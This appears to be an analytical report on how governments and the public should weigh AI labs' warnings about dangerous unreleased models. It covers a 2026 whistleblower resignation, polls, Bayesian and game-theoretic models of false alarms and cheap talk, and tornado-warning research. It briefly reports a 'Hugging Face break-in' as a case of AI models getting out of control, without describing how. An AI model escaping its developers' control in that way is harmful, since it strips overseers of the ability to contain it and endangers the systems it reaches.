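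Coxon rejected the charge that he had a financial motive. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise their price, unless Serazio is right about how investors think.

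In February, insiders' alarms had "hardly" registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In September, politicians responded within a day or two. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said that AI companies were in a blind race to build a "death machine", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues, as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported. Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so his reaction doesn't show that Coxon changed his mind. The reaction of Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, is more telling because he is among the loudest advocates of beating China at AI. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

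All this shows that Coxon got attention, which isn't the same as being believed. A view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen, and people also share claims they find ridiculous.

### Why did this warning spread?

Coxon was much less senior than several people who had said the same thing before, so his rank can't explain the response. One explanation is that his colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported his account. Newport, a critic of such claims, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. This explanation has the most to do with credibility, since a current employee presumably risks something by agreeing in public that the company's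 work could kill everyone. But Coxon's supporters all worked at the company he had just left, so they could all be making the same mistake.

The Hugging Face break-in probably helped, because it gave people a recent example of AI models getting out of control. Axios described Washington as already rattled by it. But it can't be the whole explanation. The employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in and carried far more senior names than Coxon's, yet Lichtenberg found it produced no comparable political response.

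Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI runs on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked Americans whether they would "oppose" or "support" new data centres in their area. Opposition rose from 49 per cent in February and March (1,330 adults) to 61 per cent in June and July (1,320 adults). The timing fits, since Sharma resigned as opinion was starting to turn and Coxon after it had.

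But in the same surveys, people had not become gloomier about AI itself. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 42 to 39 per cent, which could be chance. So the public that read Coxon's post in September was angrier about data centres than it had been in the winter, but probably no more afraid of the technology. Some people may have shared the post because it attacked AI companies, and a company issuing its own warning could not count on them to share it.

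The last explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, and which post starts it may depend on something as arbitrary as what an algorithm promoted that evening. A cascade would explain how Coxon could get about 25 times as many views as Leike for nearly the same message, but it would explain almost any viral post equally well. If this explanation is right, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

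With a single case, nobody can say how much each of these contributed. None of them depends on people trusting the companies.

### The November report

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made public safely. Some of the two dozen or more sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

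The report partly fits the marketing theory, because "too powerful to release" is just the sort of claim Serazio has in mind. But companies don't usually advertise by having their staff accuse the bosses of greed, and more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the two companies, would be hard to organise into a stunt. The main weakness is the sources' anonymity, because readers can't find out what jobs the sources do or how many shares they own.

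### What the polls found

In a survey for Politico a week after Coxon resigned, the polling company Public First asked Americans directly about the marketing charge. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Three other polls provide context: Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a survey of voters described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*; and a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

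| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September | Do AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it? | About half said yes; 26% said it was marketing |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | Same | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
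| Quinnipiac University | US adults, published 30 September | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
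| Reuters/Ipsos, in Political Wire | US voters, October | Do the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough? | Most said no |

People who see the warnings as a marketing stunt are therefore "a loud minority" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But people can believe Amodei is sincere without believing he is right.

Quinnipiac found that about three-quarters of Americans distrust AI leaders and about three-quarters worry about what those leaders warn about. The two groups add up to 147 per cent of the sample, so at least 47 per cent must be in both. These people may have got their worry from somewhere else, such as the news or films, or they may distrust the leaders because they think the leaders are building something dangerous.

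Both September polls came soon after Coxon's post and may reflect temporary alarm. Some evidence suggests that opinion hadn't moved far. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. This is only a rough check, because the question didn't ask about extinction.

Jain's poll shows that believing in the danger may matter little in practice. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25 per cent thought it likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and also named AI. Only around one in fourteen voters who expected extinction therefore treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general.

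None of these polls asked people to choose between companies, their employees, academics and the government as sources of a warning. The closest evidence is Quinnipiac's finding that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People evidently want someone other than the companies to do the checking. That doesn't show they would believe an outside checker in an emergency, and the low opinion of Congress and the administration in the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests that a government body might also struggle to be believed.

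### Who discounts what

Most Americans accept the labs' general warning that AI is risky, but they distrust the executives who give it and treat the issue as a low political priority. Members of Congress mostly ignored the same warning in February, but by September some in both parties were repeating it.

The executive branch has taken some warnings more seriously than others. President Trump dismisses warnings of extinction, but the government's cybersecurity agencies took the labs' specific findings about cryptography seriously enough to alert the country to them. Professional critics have responded in a similar way. Jones and Newport scorn predictions about the end of humanity, while the experts who questioned Mythos mostly disputed how serious its findings were and how much Anthropic had held back.

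It is harder to judge how people would receive precautionary notices, because none of the poll questions above mentions them. No pollster described an emergency warning, with a named model and a deadline, and asked whether people would act on it. The public's distrust of AI leaders would probably matter more in that case. Coxon's warning left people "unsure what to do next", as Fortune's reporter complained, but it also required nothing of them. If a lab wanted electricity companies to spend the next eleven weeks on repairs, they would have to pay for those repairs on the strength of its claim, and they would have much more reason to wonder about its motives.

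## How much should past false alarms lower belief in a new warning?

Suppose the lab in the invented case has raised false alarms before. It now says its unreleased model can take over electricity grids, and it wants eleven weeks of repairs to start within a fortnight. An official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much the earlier alarms should lower belief in this one. The official needs to estimate how likely the danger was before anyone warned of it, how often the lab warns when a danger is real, and how often it warns when there is none. Nobody has measured these for a frontier lab, so the inputs here are illustrative.

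### Updating on a warning

Before the lab spoke, the official thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the unrepaired grid would suffer a serious AI attack in the coming months. The lab warns of 80 per cent of real dangers, and also gives a warning on 10 per cent of the occasions when there is no danger. Out of 1,000 such occasions, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The lab would warn on 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones, so 40 of its 135 warnings would be true:

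(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30 per cent

The warning should raise the official's estimate of the danger's probability about sixfold, but the warning is still probably false. Of the lab's warnings, 70% are false alarms, close to the rate for American tornado warnings, even though the lab issues no warning on nine out of ten safe occasions. When real dangers are rare, even a fairly careful lab will issue mostly false alarms.

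If the lab warned falsely on only 2 per cent of safe occasions, it would give 19 false warnings instead of 95. The chance that a new warning was true would then be 40 out of 59, or about 68 per cent.

Past false alarms help the official judge which of these labs issued the warning. Suppose the official first thinks the 10 per cent lab and the 2 per cent lab are equally likely, and so gives a new warning a 41 per cent chance of being true. A false alarm is five times as likely to come from the careless 10 per cent lab, so one false alarm lowers that chance to 33 per cent. A second lowers it only to 30 per cent, because the official is already fairly sure the lab is careless. Trust recovers more slowly, as it would take about nineteen safe occasions without an alarm to cancel one false alarm. The official would also have to know that those occasions occurred and were safe, and labs rarely publicise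 the alarms they considered and decided not to raise.

Past false alarms should also lower belief in a new warning much less if they came from a different sort of process. If an executive wrongly predicted mass unemployment, that is a reason to doubt the executive's forecasts, but very little reason to doubt that the company's engineers can tell when a model has broken into a simulated power station. An official should judge a new specific finding mainly by the labs' record on earlier specific findings.

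### What a second opinion adds

Suppose the official asks another body to examine the warning from the 10 per cent lab. This body does its own tests and endorses 90 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones. It would endorse 36 of the 40 true warnings and about 4.75 of the 95 false ones. If it endorses this warning, the chance of danger rises to 36 / 40.75, or about 88 per cent. If it refuses, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, slightly lower than before the lab said anything.

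Now suppose the body reads only the evidence that the lab sends. It still endorses 90 per cent of the true warnings, but it also endorses half of the false ones, because evidence that misled the lab is likely to mislead anyone else who relies on it. That makes 47.5 false endorsements and 36 true ones, so the chance of danger after an endorsement is 36 / 83.5, or about 43 per cent. The official learns much less from this endorsement, though the document may look just as impressive.

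Adding more bodies of this sort wouldn't necessarily help. Endorsements from three that made their mistakes independently would raise the chance to about 71 per cent. But if all three read the same file and reasoned in the same way, the second and third endorsements would add nothing. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic had this problem when they backed his warning. How far real institutions can do better depends on their access and their staff.

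### When to act on a doubtful warning

An official doesn't have to think a warning is probably true before acting on it. Suppose the repairs would cost $5 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if the danger is real. Ordering them costs $5 billion for certain. Doing nothing costs, on average, the probability of danger multiplied by $50 billion. The repairs are therefore worthwhile when

probability of danger > cost of acting / loss averted

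which here is 5 / 50, or 10 per cent. Before the warning the official's 5 per cent was too low. At 30 per cent, doing nothing has an expected cost of $15 billion, so the official should order the repairs while believing that they will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

With these costs, a response would be justified until the lab warned falsely on about 38 per cent of safe occasions. At that rate, belief in a new warning would fall to the 10 per cent threshold, meaning nine in ten of the lab's warnings would be false. If the government were considering a $40 billion order to prevent the same loss, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Of the two endorsements, only the independent body's would justify that order.

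The calculation assumes that the action works. If the repairs would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and the official should refuse. It also assumes that the probability refers to a loss if the official does nothing, which differs from the probability that the lab's technical claim is true. Even if government testers could prove that the model can seize a grid, the rival might still keep its own version under control.

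The costs are uncertain too. Repairs to insecure equipment may be useful even if the warning is false, so their net cost may be lower than it looks. A false alarm that makes people ignore the next warning does harm beyond the wasted repairs, but how much less people respond has to be measured. The person who decides may also bear only part of the loss. If the electricity companies would pay all $5 billion for the repairs but suffer only $10 billion of the damage, they need 50 per cent confidence before the work is in their interest. They could therefore disagree with the government about what to do even if both agreed about the lab's reliability.

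The rule is also easy to abuse. If a lab put the loss at $5 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent, and almost any warning would justify the repairs. The official should therefore estimate the loss without relying on the lab. That is hardest for claims about human extinction, where the loss is so large that even a very small probability would meet the threshold, and nobody knows how to estimate probabilities that small.

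### Why avoiding every false alarm means missing real dangers

A lab that warned only when it was certain, as critics of false alarms sometimes seem to want, would miss some dangerous models. Suppose the lab gives each model a danger score and warns when the score passes a threshold. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap, because a safe model may pass a hacking exercise by luck and a dangerous one may fail it. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but also excludes some dangerous models. This is the basic trade-off in signal detection, the study of how to tell signals from noise.

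The table assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow separate bell curves of equal width, placed so that the lax bar reproduces the original lab's results. It uses the costs from the grid example and assumes that the government orders repairs after every warning.

| Bar for warning | False alarms on 950 safe occasions | Real dangers missed out of 50 | Belief after a warning | Average cost per occasion |
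|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 95 | 10 | 30% | $1.2 billion |
| Stricter | 19 | 24 | 58% | $1.4 billion |
| Very strict | 1 | 42 | 90% | $2.1 billion |

The very strict lab would have an excellent reputation, since nine in ten of its warnings would be true, but it would miss more than four-fifths of the dangers. Never warning would cost its country $2.5 billion per occasion, and the lab's warnings would reduce that cost only slightly. On these numbers, the lab with 95 false alarms is the most useful of the three, provided people keep responding to its warnings.

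The stricter lab also doesn't reach the 68 per cent calculated earlier for a lab with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, because that figure assumed the lab still caught 80 per cent of real dangers. A lab can achieve both rates only by improving its tests so that the scores for dangerous and harmless cases overlap less. If an official only demands fewer false alarms, the lab may instead raise its threshold for issuing a warning and miss more real dangers.

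### When the lab chooses its words

So far we have treated the lab like a smoke detector, with fixed error rates and no interests of its own. But real labs choose what to say, and the official knows it. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. The lab's estimate that its rival is three months behind is close to cheap talk.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when a sender and a receiver want somewhat different things. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives numerical examples, one of which fits the lab's situation. In the lab's version, the danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government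 wants its response to match the danger, while the lab wants a response 0.1 higher, perhaps because a strong response would also hold up its rival.

If the government believed exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each of them. If the government then subtracted 0.1, the lab would add 0.2, and so on. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that the sender may still be able to communicate something useful but vague. In the example, the lab can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The government responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, so it honestly says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

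A lab can't show that a danger is an emergency, because it sends the same message when it sees a danger of 0.95 as when it sees one of 0.35, and the government responds to both with 0.65. Inventing a stronger word wouldn't help, because a lab that saw the smaller danger would use it too. If the lab's bias grew to 0.25 or more, the government would learn nothing from the message, not even whether the danger was "low" or "high".

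A lab that wants its rival delayed whatever the truth can't convey anything by merely saying whether the rival is dangerous, but it may still be able to make a credible comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who always wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which good the buyer takes. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in the worked example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a lab that always wants more spending on AI defences could credibly say that the grid needs the money more than the banks do. Wolitzky acknowledges that the result is fragile, since a slight preference for one good would give the seller a reason to lie.

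There is also always an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) in which the listener ignores everything, so the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this "babbling". Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd when the two sides share a language and have compatible interests, because people normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. I am less confident that this applies to a company statement that lawyers and investor-relations staff have revised.

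These results apply only to the parts of a warning that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. The grid warning combines a testable claim about hacking with a largely untestable one about the rival. A lab could also make its warning more credible by giving up something valuable, such as the release of its own model, if a lab that didn't believe the warning would be unwilling to do the same.

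### Reputation and its abuse

Anyone who deals with a lab repeatedly can look at its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. The other person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. But a self-serving source also has a reason to do this, because it can exploit its credibility later. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

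A good record is therefore weakest as evidence when the lab would gain more from a single lie than it would lose in trust. An emergency warning that stops a rival might be such a case. Suppose the lab has earned its 2 per cent false-alarm rate over many small findings, but the official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is now exploiting that record and would issue this warning whether or not the danger was real. The official's belief in the warning then falls from 68 to about 38 per cent. If the suspicion is 20 per cent, belief falls to 17 per cent, which still justifies the $5 billion repairs but little else. Further accurate reports of small findings wouldn't remove the suspicion, because a lab planning to deceive later would have produced them too. Limiting what the lab could gain from the warning would do more to reduce it.

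Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to sources whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Honest sources are then sometimes wrong, so a false announcement doesn't prove a lie, and an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. An AI lab could likewise exaggerate a danger, see nothing happen, and truthfully say that its tests were never perfect. The exaggeration would be even harder to detect if the government had ordered repairs in the meantime. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. The equivalent for a lab might be a ban on executives trading shares around a warning, although that wouldn't remove the commercial gain from delaying a rival.

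Both models assume that honest sources tell the truth. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) drops that assumption. In its model, an adviser is either good, wanting what the decision-maker wants, or biased, always wanting a stronger response. Biased advisers raise alarms more often, so raising an alarm damages an adviser's reputation even if the alarm turns out to be correct, and staying quiet improves it.

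A good adviser who wants to be heard later may then suppress a true alarm now. The adviser cares about reputation only as a way of giving useful advice in future. If that concern is strong enough, good and biased advisers behave alike, and the decision-maker learns nothing from either. An earlier draft, Morris (1997), gives the example of a competent scientist who sees something very surprising in the laboratory and withholds it until more conservative findings have built up some credibility.

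Punishing every alarm could therefore silence honest labs first, since an opportunist who wants a strong response has more to gain from speaking. However, the draft also describes an equilibrium among equally well-informed advisers in which the good one tells the truth if the present decision matters enough compared with future ones. A lab might therefore hide a moderately worrying result and still report a catastrophic one, but moderately worrying results are often the advance warning of a catastrophic one.

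*Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) concerns analysts who choose when to predict a future event. Earlier predictions are more credible. An analyst's reputation slowly improves during silence and suffers in the short run after any prediction, with a larger penalty for later ones. If labs are at all like these analysts, a lab that waits for certainty and then gives the government two weeks' notice would be less credible and lose more reputation than one that warns earlier.

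### Investors and regulators

A public warning reaches investors as well as officials, and the lab may want to mislead them in different ways. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied the simplest version of this problem. A sender knows which of two states is true and speaks to two listeners, each of whom chooses between two actions. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener. Its claim is credible if, in both states, its payoff from telling the truth is at least as high as its payoff from lying.

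The table applies this to a lab. Each figure is what the lab gains by being honest instead of lying, in arbitrary units, so a negative figure means the lab does better by lying. The regulators would respond to a warning by making repairs, which the lab wants if the danger is real, and by delaying the lab's rival, which it wants either way.

| Audience | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Can the lab be believed? |
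|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators in private | +3 | −1 | No, a false alarm pays |
| Investors in private, if danger frightens them | −2 | +2 | No, hiding the danger pays |
| Regulators and frightened investors in public | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Investors in private, if danger excites them | +2 | −2 | No, a false alarm pays |
| Regulators and excited investors in public | +5 | −3 | No, a false alarm pays |

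If a warning would frighten investors, the lab can be believed when it addresses regulators and investors together, but not when it addresses either alone. It would like to exaggerate the danger to regulators and reassure investors, and it can't do both in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". If a warning would excite investors, the lab is tempted to exaggerate to both audiences, so neither has reason to believe a public warning.

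Excited investors can also make regulators doubt a public warning that they would have believed in private. Suppose the lab had no reason to deceive regulators, and gained 1 by telling them truthfully that a model was safe. Its private warnings to them would then be credible. In public, the 2 it would gain by exciting investors with a false warning would outweigh that 1, so regulators would have to discount the warning. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion". This is a reason to brief the government privately first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptography findings, though a private briefing doesn't help the public decide whom to believe.

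The model leaves out reputation and any possibility of checking, so it probably overstates the contrast. Laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this sort and found clear evidence that adding another audience changed what the sender communicated. More information also got through in games where the theory allowed honest communication than in games where it allowed only uninformative messages.

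Whether investors discipline a lab or subvert it therefore depends on whether Serazio is right that frightening technology attracts money. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an official could get some evidence by watching how the price moves after a warning. A rise would be a reason to trust the next public warning less, but share prices move for many reasons, so one or two warnings wouldn't settle the question.

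## Do false weather alarms make people ignore later ones?

The grid example leaves open how much less people respond to a warning after earlier ones have proved false. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, yet many Americans still take shelter when the next one comes. Some researchers find that substantially more people would take shelter if the false-alarm rate were lower, while others find no effect.

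### Shocks in the laboratory, deaths in the field

Modern research on the question began with Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who published his work in a 1984 book. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* recounts that he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that every false alarm made the warning system less credible. But people under a tornado warning can look at the sky or ring a neighbour, while his subjects had little to go on except the alarm.

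In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, using regression to separate the influence of several factors. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. A ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly, the typical difference between an area and the average) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The result held when Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

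Casualties matter more than opinions, but they are indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Simmons and Sutter could not tell whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Their regression could also adjust only for measured differences between places.

They also found that the harm from false alarms roughly equalled the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters couldn't save lives just by trading one for the other. US forecasters have made roughly that trade anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters' skill hadn't changed but that they now used a higher threshold for warning. Simmons told the Monitor he saw merit in reducing false alarms, but by his own 2009 estimates the change would have had little net effect on deaths.

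### Asking people what they did

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews about how people had responded to a recent warning. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each of 17 severe-weather events. The researchers then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years.

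People had little idea how many of their local warnings were false alarms. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 64.8 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false alarms. The actual ratio did not predict these answers once the researchers controlled for other factors, but trust in local forecasters did. People who trusted their forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

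However, the actual false-alarm ratio did predict what people had done. The published coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and nearly 40 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. People's own estimates of the ratio made no significant difference. Habit might explain why people would react to false alarms they hadn't noticed. Someone who has gone to the basement five times for nothing may stay upstairs the sixth time without ever forming a view about forecasters.

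The counties might also have differed in some other way. The 804 people lived in 17 areas, so the comparison uses at most 17 different ratios. Only 11 per cent of the households approached took part, and 31 per cent of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 per cent of the local population. Trainor and colleagues called their result the first direct numerical evidence that false alarms reduce protective action, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

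In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived, but apparently only in the long run. According to Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Ripberger and colleagues found no significant effect of recent false alarms.

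The largest of these surveys found no sign that false alarms make people complacent. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States, the region with the most tornado deaths, in the summer of 2016. Respondents guessed on average that 39 per cent of local warnings were false. The real figure was about 87 per cent, and people's guesses were unrelated to the real local rate. Roughly three in ten lived in a county where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm.

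Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. But people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by nearly 1 per cent for each percentage point added to their estimate. This doesn't necessarily mean that false alarms make people more likely to act, because someone who takes shelter at every warning has more reason to remember the times when nothing came. Respondents may also have misunderstood the question, since their estimates of how often alarms were false had almost no relation to their estimates of how accurate the alerts were.

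Lim and colleagues also asked people what they would do after a false alarm. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow it, while 38 per cent said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but not more anger. The researchers concluded that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it.

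### Why the findings conflict

Sawada and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 640 undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which found that the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1 per cent for each percentage-point rise in the *perceived* false-alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

| Study | Higher real ratio | Higher perceived ratio |
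|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | – |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No link with action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Lower perceived accuracy | Less trust, so less intention to act |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | – | Less sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues | No link with action | More protective action |

Some of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Real and perceived false alarm ratios are so weakly related that we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Ripberger and colleagues asked about an imaginary tornado, and people may imagine themselves acting more bravely or sensibly than they would in a real one. Trainor and colleagues asked about real behaviour within a month, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older.

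A county's average false alarm rate may also be a poor measure of what any one resident has experienced. Some residents will have slept through half the warnings or moved in last year, and others will count a warning as correct if the tornado was five miles away.

The studies may disagree less than they seem to about the effect of actual false alarm ratios. Within the published margins of error, the data from Trainor and colleagues are consistent with the odds of acting falling by 7 to 28 per cent for every ten-point rise in the ratio. Two of the surveys by Lim and colleagues are consistent with anything from a 6 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise. A true fall of 6 or 7 per cent would be at the edge of both ranges, and the Trainor range is probably too narrow because it comes from only 17 areas. False alarms may therefore have a real but small effect.

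Sawada and colleagues suggest another reason why surveys struggle to detect an effect from false alarms. If a weather service already sets its warning threshold about right, small differences between regions will barely change the damage, so comparing regional averages will give a weak signal. They recommend tracking how behaviour changes after recent warnings, which is slower and more expensive.

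### The size of the effect in experiments

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing who gets the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. The 354 students paid $1,000 in play money each time they salted the roads and $5,000 if they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing. Some received advice on when to salt. In one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64 per cent), and in another, 38 of 56 (68 per cent).

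The students with more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and earned less. On average, they were wrong to be put off, because salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above one in five, and nearly one in three of the recommendations they received was right. But reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference, and both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. These mixed results may be why Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against the cry-wolf effect while other researchers cite it as evidence for it.

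*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with a clearer measurement. In it, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played through ten imaginary seasons. Each season, they saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, labelled as a warning if it was 60 per cent or more, and then stated how many of their 500 points they would spend on full protection. One group had accurate forecasts throughout. Another group's forecasts exaggerated the danger in the first nine seasons, so about 58 per cent of its warnings were false, compared with 25 per cent in the accurate group.

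In the tenth season both groups saw accurate forecasts. Among people who received a warning, those used to accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those used to false alarms offered 305. More than doubling the false-alarm ratio thus reduced offers by about 8 per cent, or 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. But the effect lasted, since false alarms in the first three seasons mattered about as much as those in the last three.

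People could reasonably have reacted much more strongly to the false alarms. In the accurate group, 75 per cent of warnings had come true, compared with 42 per cent in the false-alarm group. Someone who relied only on that record and was indifferent to risk would have offered about 370 points in the first group and 210 in the second, a gap of 160. Nine seasons were too few to justify adjusting that far, but the actual gap was only 25 points.

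A third group received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. Its members paid more for protection than the group with accurate forecasts, whether or not they got a warning. Misses may therefore make people more careful, though Ripberger and colleagues found that misses also damage trust in the forecaster.

The size of this effect matters for the choice between the lax lab and the stricter lab in the grid example, whose false-alarm ratios were 70 and 42 per cent respectively. The lax lab did more good when the government followed every warning, but it would do less good than the stricter lab if the government ignored more than about one in five of the lax lab's warnings and still followed all of the stricter lab's. The lax lab would still do more good if the effect were like the one Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured, but it might not if the effect were as large as Trainor and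 colleagues found.

### Does it help to state a probability?

LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the chance of frost to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. In the British experiment, people also responded more to the stated probability than to their history of false alarms. Even those who had been misled for nine seasons offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability.

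Giving a probability likely helps because the forecaster admits in advance that the event may not happen. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of frost isn't wrong if the night stays mild. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, an experiment built on a similar choice between paying for protection and risking a loss, supports this explanation. Flat recommendations to take protective action worked less well than probabilities, because they conveyed false certainty and so were prone to the cry-wolf effect. Flat recommendations worked better when the right course was to carry on as normal. Giving people both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each, but there was little evidence that explaining how risk figures lead to a recommendation could replace the figures.

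Experimenters have tested this mainly on people playing for small sums, with forecasts that nobody had a motive to distort.

### Close calls

Hurricane researchers have mostly not found a cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter, in which earlier false alarms had no significant effect on whether people evacuated the next time. One plausible reason is that people can watch a hurricane approach for days and see it turn away, so they know the forecasters were warning about something real.

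Barnes and colleagues proposed counting close calls separately to capture this distinction. Many people seem to draw it themselves. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and some of these said that forecasters had lied to them. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning has proved false, or why, so people have to decide which kind it was.

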